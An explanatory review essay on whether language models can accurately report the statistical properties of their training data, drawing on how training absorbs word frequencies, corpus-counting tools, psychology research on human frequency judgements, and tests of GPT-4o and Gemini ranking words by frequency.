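# Can language models accurately report statistical properties of their own training data?

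## What a model absorbs from its data, and what it would mean to report it

A language model is a computer program that, given the words so far, assigns a probability to every possible next word. It writes text by repeatedly drawing the next word from those probabilities. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model learns its probabilities by training on a large body of text, called the corpus, which for recent models runs to trillions of words. Regularities in the corpus, such as which names come up often or how people tend to answer a question, affect the probabilities it learns.

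Research on self-report examines whether a model can describe the regularities it absorbs from its training data. A self-report is a model's statement, in words or numbers, about its data, its knowledge or its behaviour. Most developers keep their corpora secret, so a trustworthy self-report would be an easy way to find out what went into a model. Whether to trust one depends on how training works and on the exact question.

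### How prediction soaks up frequencies

Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its data. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model works through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and learns to predict each from those before it. Two shorter rounds follow, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, the other on long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good answers. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its two follow-up rounds took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Fine-tuning means training an existing model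 further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it in post-training, and experimenters use it to teach a model content they control.

Learning to predict words teaches a model how often they occur in a given context, because the penalty used in training is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose the phrase "a cup of" occurs 100 times in a corpus, 70 times before "tea" and 30 times before "coffee". At each occurrence, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "tea" the probability q and "coffee" the rest, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 when q is 0.5 and 0.765 when q is 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.611, when q is 0.7, which is the frequency of "tea" in the text. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, the billions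 of numbers inside it, in whatever direction lowers the penalty. This moves q towards 0.7 without solving the equation or explicitly counting words.

The same holds for the corpus as a whole. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that fitting the probability of entire texts is the same as fitting every next-word distribution at once, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward the corpus frequencies in common contexts and only weakly in rare ones. Contexts also share parameters, so what the model learns from "a mug of" affects its predictions after "a cup of". This sharing lets the model handle sentences nobody has written before, but it also means that its 0.7 is never quite a frequency counted from the corpus.

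This procedure does not record totals, and a model would not have room for a complete table of them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimate comes from small models, but if it holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, that model can store about 3.6 gigabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) puts the size of a table of counts for every five-token sequence in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus at 28 terabytes, which is nearly 8,000 times that capacity.

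Space can't be the whole explanation, though. A model has perhaps a hundred thousand distinct tokens, and a list of their counts would fit in under a megabyte. Early in training, models behave a bit as if they had such a list. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested the Pythia models, another open family, on nonsense text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. Within the first few hundred training steps, the models learned to predict this text well, then got worse at it for a while. The paper tentatively attributes the decline to richer features crowding out the simple ones.

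A deeper problem is that a model may be unable to state a frequency it uses. It can use the frequency of "tea" after "a cup of" to predict the next word, but the question "How often does the word 'tea' occur in your training text?" is just another context for it to continue. Pretraining pushes its answer towards whatever followed such questions in the corpus, which was hardly ever a true count of that corpus.

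### Four kinds of property

"Statistical properties of the training data" covers several different things, and a model could be good at one and hopeless at another.

The simplest statistical property is exposure, the number of times an item occurs in the training text. Counting is enough to answer a question like "Which of these two surnames did you see more often?" The distribution of answers to a question is slightly harder to measure. For example, among all the passages that name somebody's favourite season, what percentage name each season? To check a model's answer, one first has to decide which passages to include.

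Training data can also reflect rules or parameters that appear nowhere in it. For example, a thousand documents might each record one toss of the same weighted coin, without any of them giving the coin's bias. A model that states the bias correctly has pooled evidence across all thousand documents, which takes more than recalling any one of them.

Finally, one can ask a model about a tendency it acquired from the data. If fine-tuning on reckless investment decisions has made a model reckless, for example, one can ask it how much risk it tends to take. This question is about the model's behavior and not the data that caused it, so one can check the answer against what the model does.

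### Data, world and behaviour

The same statistic can have different values in the training data, in the world, and in the model's own output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 per cent of the nurses in some country are women, that 95 per cent of the pronouns for nurses in an assistant's training text are "she", and that the assistant, whose post-training discouraged stereotypes, writes "she" in 60 of its 100 short stories about a nurse. If somebody asks the assistant how often nurses are women in its training text, "85 per cent" is the wrong answer, because 85 per cent is the share among the country's nurses. The answer would seem excellent in almost any conversation, since people usually want the real-world figure.

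In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that "nurse" appears near "hospital" because of what the word means and near "she" because of how a particular society is arranged, and that pretraining cannot distinguish the two. Aboulalaâ makes the more general point that "no term in its objective refers to the world", so facts enter the model only through text.

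A model's behaviour matches its data fairly closely until the end of pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pretrained model should be roughly calibrated. The texts it gives high probability should together make up about the same share of the corpus as the total probability it assigns them. Post-training adds other goals and can drastically narrow the model's choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when such models were asked to pick evenly among several options, more than 94 per cent of calls gave the same option. Sampling an assistant many times is therefore a poor substitute for looking at its data.

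### Scoring an answer

Research in this field relies mainly on two measures. Suppose that, of all the mentions of American states in a corpus, 60 per cent are of Texas, 30 per cent of Ohio and 10 per cent of Utah. When asked for these shares, a model gives 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the items. It replaces each number with its rank, takes the difference d between each item's two ranks, and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) for n items without ties. The result is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The model and the corpus both rank Texas first, Ohio second and Utah third, so every d is 0 and the rank correlation is 1.

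KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) looks at the percentages. For each item one multiplies the true share by the logarithm of the true share over the stated share, then adds up the results:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 ≈ 0.04

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural ones. Someone who used the model's stated shares to predict the next mention would incur a penalty, as described earlier, that is 0.04 higher per mention, on average, than someone who used the true shares. Zero would mean an exact match. The measure is asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives a different value, about 0.047. If the model had left Utah out, the divergence would be infinite, because the model would have given a share of zero to something that does occur in the data.

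The two scores can disagree badly. A model that stated 35, 33 and 32 would keep its perfect rank correlation despite getting the shares badly wrong, and its divergence would rise to about 0.18. If the true shares were instead 36, 34 and 30, and the model swapped the first two, the divergence would be only 0.001, but the rank correlation would drop to 0.5. A high rank correlation is evidence that a model has the order right, but people too often read it as evidence about the amounts.

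### Counting in an open corpus

All of this assumes that somebody knows the true shares, which requires access to the corpus. Many developers release a model's parameters but not its training text. Only a few projects, including Olmo, Marin, Apertus and K2-V2, release both. Exact checks of a model's reports about its pretraining data are possible for these models and a few older ones such as Pythia, but nobody outside the companies can run them on the leading commercial systems. Experimenters usually get around this with a planted statistic, a regularity they put into fine-tuning data without ever stating it, so that they know the right answer in advance.

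Even with access to the corpus, reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, instead searches a sorted list of every stretch of text that runs from some position to the end. For the string "banana", the list in alphabetical order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The entries that begin with "an" (ana, anana) are next to each other, so finding where that block begins and ends gives the count of "an", which is 2. Infini-gram stores such a list, called a suffix array, for a whole corpus, as pointers to positions in the text. Because the list is sorted, the search can repeatedly halve the range it has to check, and about forty halvings are enough for a trillion entries. An average count takes under 20 milliseconds.

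Infini-gram's public service counts 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (*API Endpoint*). It also returns conditional frequencies, such as how often "processing" follows "natural language", which is the count of "natural language processing" divided by the count of "natural language". Pretraining pushes a model's predicted probabilities towards these frequencies. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a newer version, covers 46 terabytes of text with an index less than half that size.

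These counts are exact, but they are counts of strings, so the total for "Washington" combines references to a president, a city and a state. Nik Khah (2026) notes in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* that a search misses copies of a sentence that have a curly quotation mark or a moved line break, so the count is only a minimum for how often the model saw the sentence. A match also doesn't show that a passage influenced the model. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) trace a model's output back to identical passages in its training data, but they warn against treating those passages as causes of the output.

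### Where a right answer could come from

Suppose a model reports that Texas came up more often than Utah in its training text, and a search of that text confirms it. The model could have reached this answer in at least four ways.

To report how often an item occurred in its training data, a model needs a trace of exposure, meaning something in its parameters that varies with that frequency and also drives its answer. Frequency does leave a measurable signal. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a simple linear formula reproduces a model's internal step from, say, "John Lennon" to "The Beatles". The formula fits better the more often the two names occur together. From such measurements, a separate statistical program could estimate how often a name had occurred to within a factor of ten about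 70 per cent of the time. The estimates are rough. On a second model, the method put the count for "Princess Diana" at 5,826 when she was paired with Prince William and at 131 when she was paired with Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094. The estimates also came from an outside program, so they don't show that the model itself can use the signal when someone asks about frequency.

A second route is general knowledge of what is common. A model that has learned that Texas has many more people than Utah can guess that Texas appears more often in its training data. A third is text about AI systems. Corpora contain articles on what language models learn from and how they are biased, and a model can repeat these as if describing itself. Such text may also help make its own claims true, if the subtitle of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is right that "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling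 (Mis)alignment". The last route is inference from the question, since someone who asks whether a coin is biased probably has a biased coin in mind.

All four routes lead back to the corpus in the loose sense that a model's knowledge comes from its data, but they differ in whether the answer would change if the counts changed. Suppose a corpus mentions Utah twice as often as Texas but still gives both populations correctly. Asked which state appears more often, a model relying on a trace of exposure would switch its answer to Utah. A model relying on general knowledge would still answer Texas, which would now be wrong, and neither stock phrases about AI nor hints in the question would correct it. Only an answer that changes with the counts is a report on the data. The others are guesses that any well-read outsider could make, so they don't involve privileged access, meaning knowledge of the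 model that the model has and an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

The routes are hard to tell apart in practice because famous things also tend to appear more often in training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 names appear in the Olmo corpus and compared the counts with visits to the matching Wikipedia pages. The average rank correlation was 0.76. Among the rarest names it was 0.10, though some of that drop comes from the narrower range of counts, which weakens any correlation. Nik Khah ran into the same problem with sentences, using two families of models whose corpora contained the same sentences in different numbers. At ordinary counts, having seen a sentence more often made it only very slightly easier to predict (a rank correlation of about −0.08, where −1 would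 be a perfect link). Above roughly a thousand copies the effect looked strong, but those sentences were famous lines that appeared many times in both corpora, so the comparison could not separate exposure from fame.

So a model with no access to its own exposure could still score well on a test of well-known items. It would go wrong where the corpus differs from the world, for instance where one website or point of view makes up far more of the text than anyone would guess. Auditors have the most reason to ask about those cases.

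## How well people report frequencies they absorbed without trying

People also absorb frequencies without trying, and psychologists have studied how well they can report them since at least the 1950s. Most English speakers could say at once that E is more common than Q, though hardly anyone counts letters while reading. Picking up regularities from experience, without instruction and often without intent, is called statistical learning, and it begins before people can talk.

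### Infants, adults and invented languages

In the mid-1990s Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested statistical learning in 8-month-old infants. Aslin and Saffran (2025) recall that researchers had long assumed early language learning happens by mere exposure, but did not know what kinds of information infants could track. The team studied how infants find words in speech, which has few reliable pauses between words. One clue is that a syllable is easier to predict from the one before it within a word than across a word boundary. In "pretty baby", "ty" is likely to follow "pre", but many syllables besides "ba" can follow "ty". The transitional probability from one syllable to the next is the frequency of the pair divided by the frequency of its first syllable.

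Each of 24 infants heard two minutes of a synthetic voice that ran together four invented words, such as *bidaku* and *padoti*, without pauses or stress. The stream contained 45 copies of each word in random order, with no word repeated back to back. The transitional probability between syllables was 1 within a word and about a third between words. The infants then heard one string at a time, repeated for as long as they looked at a blinking light. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to strings that put the same syllables in a new order. Infants who know something well tend to prefer what is new, so the difference suggests that they could tell the two apart.

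Another 24 infants had a harder test, in which the strings that weren't words joined the end of one word to the start of the next. The infants had heard each of these strings about 15 times in the stream, compared with 45 times for each word. They still listened longer to the joined strings, for 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 for the words. They might have been tracking how often whole strings occurred rather than transitional probabilities. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, matched the two kinds of string for frequency, and infants still told them apart.

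All the evidence here is a difference of less than a second in listening time, averaged over a group. Adults can also answer questions about what they learned. In 1967 Arthur Reber gave ten adults 20 strings of letters to memorise, built from P, S, T, V and X. The strings came from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from entrance to exit and writing down the letters produces a grammatical string. Reber told the adults only after they had memorised the strings that these followed rules, then asked which of 44 new strings followed them too. They were right about 79 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, but they could not state the rules. *Implicit Learning*, a later history of the field by Paul Reber (not Arthur), Batterink and colleagues, describes participants as becoming sensitive to the statistical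 structure "seemingly without any awareness".

### Does memory record frequency automatically?

Hasher and Zacks (1984) argued in *Automatic processing of fundamental information* that people store how often things happen whether or not they intend to remember it. If storing a frequency takes no effort, then intention, practice, age and ability should make little difference to how well people do it. This was a risky prediction, because all of these can matter a good deal when people try to recall the words on a list.

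Early experiments suggested that people absorb frequencies without trying. Attig and Hasher (1980), in *The processing of frequency information by adults*, played a list of 30 words, each repeated between zero and seven times, to groups with average ages of 22, 43 and 68. All three groups were equally sensitive to differences in frequency, and knowing about the test beforehand didn't help. In a related experiment, second-graders did as well as college students, and practice at counting did not improve adults' scores. Hasher, Zacks and colleagues (1987), in *Truly incidental encoding frequency information*, hid from participants that there was anything to remember. Participants solved anagrams, completed sentences or named pictures, and then got a surprise question about how often each item had appeared. They answered reliably, and people who had known that a frequency test was coming did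 no better.

The strict version of the claim has not held up. Several of these results are failures to find a difference, which are common with small samples. A later study found a modest decline with age that such samples could well have missed. Moshe Naveh-Benjamin and John Jonides reported in 1986 that frequency judgements changed with the load of a competing task, people's strategies and whether they intended to learn.

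How people retrieve a frequency also affects what they report. In *A Developmental Evaluation of Frequency Memory for Actions* (1996), children and adults estimated how often actions had come up in lists and stories. The results supported the idea that both groups store frequencies automatically, but the estimates shifted when the experimenters made the separate occurrences harder to retrieve. So people can store frequency information and still report it poorly when asked in a particular way.

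People also have trouble keeping sources apart. In the experiments in *Misjudging Situational Frequency*, some items appeared both in a list and in the experimenter's remarks outside it. Mentions in one setting affected people's estimates for the other. Someone may therefore have a good sense of how common a word is but not know how much of that sense comes from a particular book.

People store a good deal of information about frequency with little effort and no plan to use it. This weaker claim has held up, and it is still surprising.

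### The right order and the wrong amounts

In 1953 Fred Attneave asked people to judge the relative frequency of every letter in the alphabet. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) reanalysed his data in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* and found a correlation of 0.79 between the true frequencies and the median judgements. People rated rare letters too high and common ones too low, a pattern psychologists call regression. On average, the judgements lay about 70 per cent of the way from the true value to the mean of all letters.

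With 26 letters, the mean share is 100/26, or 3.85 per cent. People following Attneave's pattern would estimate about 5.7 per cent for a letter that makes up 10 per cent of text, and about 2.8 per cent for one that makes up 0.5 per cent. They would judge the first letter to be only about twice as common as the second, when it is 20 times as common.

Judgements of word frequency look similar. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's judgements of letter and word frequency closely followed the real frequencies, but they add that such judgements are more accurate about order than about size. People make mistakes with absolute counts even when the counts are small. Hockley (1984), in *Retrieval of item frequency information in a continuous memory task*, asked people how many times they had already seen an item in a long, continuous series. No item appeared more than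 five times, but the share of correct answers still fell as the true count rose.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied causes of death instead of letters. The true frequencies of these causes vary enormously. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes, ranging from smallpox, which no longer killed anybody in the United States, to heart disease. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters chose the more likely cause of death and estimated how many times more likely it was. Participants could generally choose correctly when the true ratio was at least 2 to 1.

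Some of the mistakes were enormous, though. Strokes killed 1.85 times as many people as all accidents, but only 20 per cent of the students chose strokes as the more common cause of death, and the students' average estimate was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. A majority thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. Ninety-nine per cent knew that motor accidents killed more people than diabetes, but they put the ratio at 356 to 1 on average, when it was actually 1.4 to 1.

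In the paper's five experiments, people overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, much as they do with letters. They also exaggerated the frequency of particular causes, such as dramatic, heavily publicized ones. Participants did no better when they were told about these biases and asked to avoid them.

These may not all be errors of memory. Someone who remembers exactly how often newspapers mention murder and diabetes can still be wrong about how many people each one kills. Lichtenstein and colleagues scored their participants against mortality statistics, and they list disproportionate exposure among the likely sources of bias. Their results therefore reflect both what people had been exposed to and how accurately they reported it. To separate the two, an experimenter has to control the exposure.

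### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, did control it in some of their experiments. They proposed that people often judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. It usually works because frequent things are easier to recall, and it is quick because people can sense how easy recall would be without recalling any examples. Given seven seconds, participants estimated how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed.

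The heuristic should fail when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman played people lists of 39 names. Some lists named 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. Of 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered. On average, they came up with about 12 of the very famous people but only about eight of the others.

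Everybody had heard the whole list just before answering, so uneven news coverage can't explain this mistake. But the counts were 19 and 20, so the experiment mainly shows what sways people's answers when the counts are nearly equal. It doesn't show that fame could keep people from noticing a difference as large as 10 versus 30.

Association between words has a similar effect. In another of the experiments, people heard related pairs such as "lion–tiger" exactly as often as unrelated pairs with the same second word, but judged the related pairs to be more frequent. Although association biased their estimates, they still gave higher estimates to pairs they had heard three times than to pairs they had heard twice.

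In the best-known experiment in the paper, participants judged whether a letter such as K is more common as the first letter of a word or as the third. It is easier to think of words that start with K, so availability predicts that people will choose the first position. In English text, K, L, N, R and V are more common in third position. Of 152 participants, 105 chose the first position for most of these letters, and the median estimate for each letter was 2 to 1 in favor of the first position.

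Sedlmeier and colleagues objected that these five letters are unusual. Twelve of the 20 consonants are more common in first position, so anyone who judged the five letters by what is true of most consonants would get all five wrong. They ran their own version in German, with vowels as well as consonants, and asked about the first and second positions. To measure availability directly, they gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in a given position, and timed another 20 as they thought of a single word. On both measures, students found words more easily for the first position than for the second for almost every letter.

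People's judgements did not. They followed the true proportions, with regression toward 50 per cent:

estimate = true percentage − 0.7 × (true percentage − 50)

Of the German words with R as their first or second letter, for example, about 20 per cent have it first, and the formula predicts an estimate of 41 per cent. For G, the true figure is 98.9 per cent and the prediction is about 65 per cent. In the largest of the three studies, 390 students judged one letter each. The effect size, on a scale like a correlation's, was 0.65 for the true proportions, 0.35 for the number of words people could produce and 0.45 for the speed.

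This is strong evidence about German letters, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. Regression toward 50 per cent can raise a low estimate only as far as 50, and the American participants put the first position at 67. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that these participants may have included words of one and two letters, which they had been instructed to leave out. A small English replication by Peter White also had mixed results. His participants were right about five consonants that are more common in first position and about N, R and V, but not about K and L.

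Availability looks like one of several influences on frequency judgments. In *Judgments Relative to Patterns*, Kusev, Ayton and colleagues showed people mixed sequences of cities and animals and found that the order of the items affected which category seemed more frequent. People could judge one category to be more frequent while recalling more members of the other, so they were not simply counting what they recalled.

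### How a memory can yield a frequency without a counter

If people neither keep a running count nor add up the examples they recall, it is unclear how they judge frequency. *Judgments of Frequency and Recognition Memory in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1988) offers an answer with a computer simulation called MINERVA 2, in which every experience leaves its own trace. Each trace is a list of features with the values +1, −1 or 0, where 0 marks a feature that memory failed to store. Ten encounters with a word leave ten traces, but the model doesn't store a count of them.

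The model treats a question about a word as a probe and compares it with every trace at once. To get each similarity, it multiplies the probe and the trace feature by feature, adds up the products and divides by the number of features that are nonzero in at least one of them. It then cubes each similarity and adds up the results to get the frequency judgement. Cubing leaves a perfect match at 1 but shrinks a similarity of 0.5 to 0.125, so partial matches add much less to the total.

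Suppose somebody has seen "lamp" three times, "lamb" once and "desk" never, and each word has an invented code of four features. The codes for "lamp" and "lamb" differ in one feature, and the memory trace of the third "lamp" has lost one feature. The table gives the cubed similarity of each probe word to each trace.

| Trace in memory | Probe "lamp" (+1, +1, −1, −1) | Probe "lamb" (+1, +1, −1, +1) | Probe "desk" (−1, +1, −1, +1) |
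|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| lamp (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| lamp (+1, 0, −1, −1) | 0.422 | 0.016 | −0.016 |
| lamb (+1, +1, −1, +1) | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Sum | 2.55 | 1.27 | 0.11 |

For the third trace and the probe "lamp", the products are 1, 0, 1 and 1. They add up to 3, so the similarity is 3/4, and its cube is 0.422.

The sums put the three words in the right order, but their sizes are wrong in the same way as human judgements. The sum for "lamp" is only twice the sum for "lamb", although "lamp" appeared three times as often, and the sum for "desk" is slightly above zero although it never appeared. Each word adds to the sums for words that resemble it, which raises the sums for rare words more than those for common ones. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this explanation of regression by feeding MINERVA 2 pairs of visual patterns that overlapped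 to different degrees. There was almost no regression when the patterns didn't overlap, but a lot when they overlapped heavily. A small neural network, which stores no separate traces and only adjusts its connections, behaved the same way.

To answer "three times", a person must also turn the sum into a number. The model does this by comparing the sum with cut-off points. Poorly placed cut-offs would make the numbers inaccurate without changing their order.

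The model doesn't fit every result. In *When encoding fails*, Hintzman and Curran (1995) repeatedly showed people an item and then tested whether they could tell it from a very similar one. After the first few showings, people hardly got better at this, but their estimates of how often they had seen the item kept rising. If each showing left a new trace with its own chance of including the detail they had missed, their ability to tell the items apart should have kept improving too. People can evidently keep registering how often they have seen something after they have mostly stopped learning its details.

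### Knowing something and being able to say it

Reber's participants could sort new strings but not state the rules, which suggested that they had learned the rules unconsciously. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed the simpler explanation that people learn which pairs of letters go together and are aware of these pairs. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, gave people only a list of the letter pairs in the study strings, which was not enough to work out any high-level rule. The results showed the same pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of access to the abstract grammar.

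On this view, people could not report the grammar's rules because they had learned something like a table of common pairs instead. A failed report can therefore mean that the experimenter asked about something people never learned.

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, tested the same people's knowledge in several ways. After memorising strings, participants sorted new ones, described in their own words the rules they were using, and judged isolated parts of strings. Their judgements of the parts were good enough to explain how well they sorted, but the rules they described were not. Participants left out of their descriptions much of the knowledge they showed when asked about specific fragments.

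*Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Statistical Learning* (Batterink, Reber and colleagues, 2015) made a similar comparison, using streams of nonsense words like those the infants heard. Adults picked out the words in a forced choice and said whether they remembered each one. In a separate task, they pressed a button as fast as possible when they heard a particular syllable. They were more often right in the forced choice when they felt they remembered the word, so some of their knowledge was conscious. They also reacted faster to syllables that the earlier part of a word made predictable, but their forced-choice accuracy did not predict how much they sped up. This may mean that people hold two separate kinds of knowledge about the same stream, though two noisy measures can also fail to correlate when there is only one kind.

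People find it even harder to report how past experience affected their behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe students who memorised word pairs, such as "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, in this case Tide, and learning them roughly doubled the share of students who gave those answers, from about 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had thought of Tide, the students rarely mentioned the word pairs. They said, for instance, that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. In another study, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings took the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

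Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour using a general theory of why anyone would act that way, rather than by observing its cause. Outsiders who only read a description of the situation tend to give the same explanations. Such an explanation can still be right when the real cause is one that most people would think of, but it is then no evidence that people have privileged access to the causes of their behaviour.

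People usually report frequencies better than this, especially when they only have to compare them. In a 1972 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, five people ranked accidents and crimes by frequency fairly well but did poorly when they had to estimate the numbers. Ranking two things requires only a sense of which is more common, while giving a number also requires a scale, and stating a rule requires the right words. But lopsided experience can still distort a simple comparison, as it did for the students who wrongly ranked accidents far above strokes.

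## Ranking words by how common they are

People can rank letters and words by frequency fairly well, though they misjudge how often each one occurs. Language models can take the same test, and their answers are easy to check because linguists have already counted the words in several large corpora. Davies (2025), a retired professor of corpus linguistics, put such questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a group of papers titled *Corpora and AI / LLMs*.

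He checked most answers against COCA, the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains one billion words balanced across genres. For web text he used iWeb, which has 14 billion words. Each corpus comes with a carefully reviewed list of its 60,000 most frequent words.

Neither corpus is the training data of either model, so the tests measure knowledge of English. For ordinary words, this is a reasonable stand-in for knowledge of the training data, since "speedy" is more common than "pestilential" in almost any large English corpus. But even a perfect score could come from general knowledge of English rather than a record of how often the model saw each word in training.

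### Common words and easy comparisons

The easiest task was to list the 150 most common words in English. Uchida (2024) had already compared COCA with a GPT model's list, but counted a word as a mismatch even if it ranked 98th in one list and 102nd in the other. Davies counted only words that were in the top 100 of one list and missing from the top 150 of the other. By this measure, each model left out only four or five of COCA's top 100. Gemini's omissions oddly included "for" and "my", but either model's list would do for most purposes.

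GPT-4o did worse when Davies asked for the most common words on web pages. It left out 22 of iWeb's top 100, including "I", "he" and "my", and included "website", "click" and "email", which aren't in iWeb's top 150 because web pages consist mostly of ordinary prose. GPT-4o seems to have relied on a general idea of what websites are like, even though web pages probably made up much of its training text. Gemini's list had some of the same web words but left out only two of iWeb's top 100.

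GPT-4o and Gemini were both good at ranking words by frequency. Davies gave them ten sets of five adjectives, each in alphabetical order, and asked them to put the most frequent first. The correct order for one set was "similar", "silent", "sticky", "strenuous", "scanty", which range in rank from 751 to 31,312 in COCA. Half of the sets used words typical of one kind of text, such as fiction or film dialogue. GPT-4o ordered all ten sets correctly. Gemini ordered seven correctly and swapped one pair in each of the others. Random guessing would order a set correctly about once in 120 tries.

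These comparisons were easy, because most words were at least twice as far down COCA's list as the word before. A harder test used 25 adjectives, five from near each of ranks 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000. Davies gave the models all 25 at once and asked which five belonged at each level. GPT-4o was off by 0.72 levels on average and Gemini by 1.04.

Sorting the words at random would put them an average of 1.6 levels away from the right one. A word from the first or fifth level would be equally likely to end up 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 levels away, which averages 2. The average is 1.4 for the second and fourth levels and 1.2 for the middle one. Both models had smaller average errors than 1.6. GPT-4o put 11 words at the right level and Gemini put eight, while random sorting would average five. With only 25 words, random sorting would match Gemini's average error about once in a hundred tries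 and GPT-4o's far more rarely. Davies thinks the models probably did at least as well as humans would, but he didn't test any humans.

GPT-4o's worst mistake was "constituent", which it ranked near 10,000, while COCA ranks it near 40,000. COCA's rank is for the adjective, as in "constituent parts". The noun is much more common, so GPT-4o may have ranked the noun instead of the adjective Davies meant.

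### Naming a word at a given rank

Davies also gave the models a rank and asked for five adjectives near it. GPT-4o's words were off by about 18,800 ranks on average and Gemini's by about 16,100. Both errors are larger than the 10,000-rank gap between levels in the sorting test. The table gives the average COCA rank of the five words each model offered.

| Rank requested | GPT-4o's words | Gemini's words |
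|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 9,000 |
| 20,000 | 9,300 | 8,700 |
| 30,000 | 12,600 | 20,200 |
| 40,000 | 16,400 | 16,500 |
| 50,000 | 12,700 | 23,000 |

All 25 of the words GPT-4o gave Davies were more common than he had requested, and so were 22 of Gemini's. For rank 50,000, GPT-4o gave "volatile", which is at 7,828, and Gemini gave "ubiquitous", at 8,603. Davies correctly notes that the words the models ranked as rare were of medium frequency. But a few lines earlier, he writes that a word GPT-4o placed at about 30,000 was really at about 11,000 or, "more likely", at about 49,000, which contradicts his own table.

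By this measure, GPT-4o did slightly worse than chance. Someone picking words at random from the 60,000-word list would miss the requested ranks by about 18,300 on average. Always picking a word near rank 30,000 would reduce the average miss to 12,000.

### Why judging may be easier than producing

Everything the model has learned about a word can affect its answer when that word appears in the question. If the model has to produce the word itself, it relies on its next-word probabilities, which favour common words over rare ones. A request for rare words may also resemble the many texts that teach advanced vocabulary, which are full of words like "meticulous" and "ubiquitous" that learners find difficult but newspapers use all the time. If so, the models offered words that people call rare, most of which are not actually rare.

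But the models also had more information about the scale in the sorting test. Davies told them that five words belonged at each level, so they only had to get the order right. To name a word near rank 40,000, a model also needs to know how obscure words at that rank are, which few linguists could say offhand.

Scoring both tests by order alone removes most of the gap. The rank correlation between the models' levels and COCA's ranks, calculated from Davies's tables, is 0.72 for GPT-4o in the sorting test and 0.61 in the naming test. For Gemini it is 0.54 and 0.56. These figures are rough because each is based on 25 words, but they suggest that the models could still partly rank words by rarity even when they had to produce the words. Like people, the models were much worse at giving numbers than at ordering words.

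A test with phrases is better evidence that judging is easier, because it doesn't require a scale. In the part of *Corpora and AI / LLMs* on phrases, Davies asked GPT-4o for the nouns that most often follow "dark". It suggested "night", "sky", "room", "shadow" and "cloud", none of which is in the top five of either corpus. He then asked it to rank a mix of its own phrases and the real top five from COCA. GPT-4o ranked "dark side", "dark matter" and "dark ages", all from COCA, above its own suggestions.

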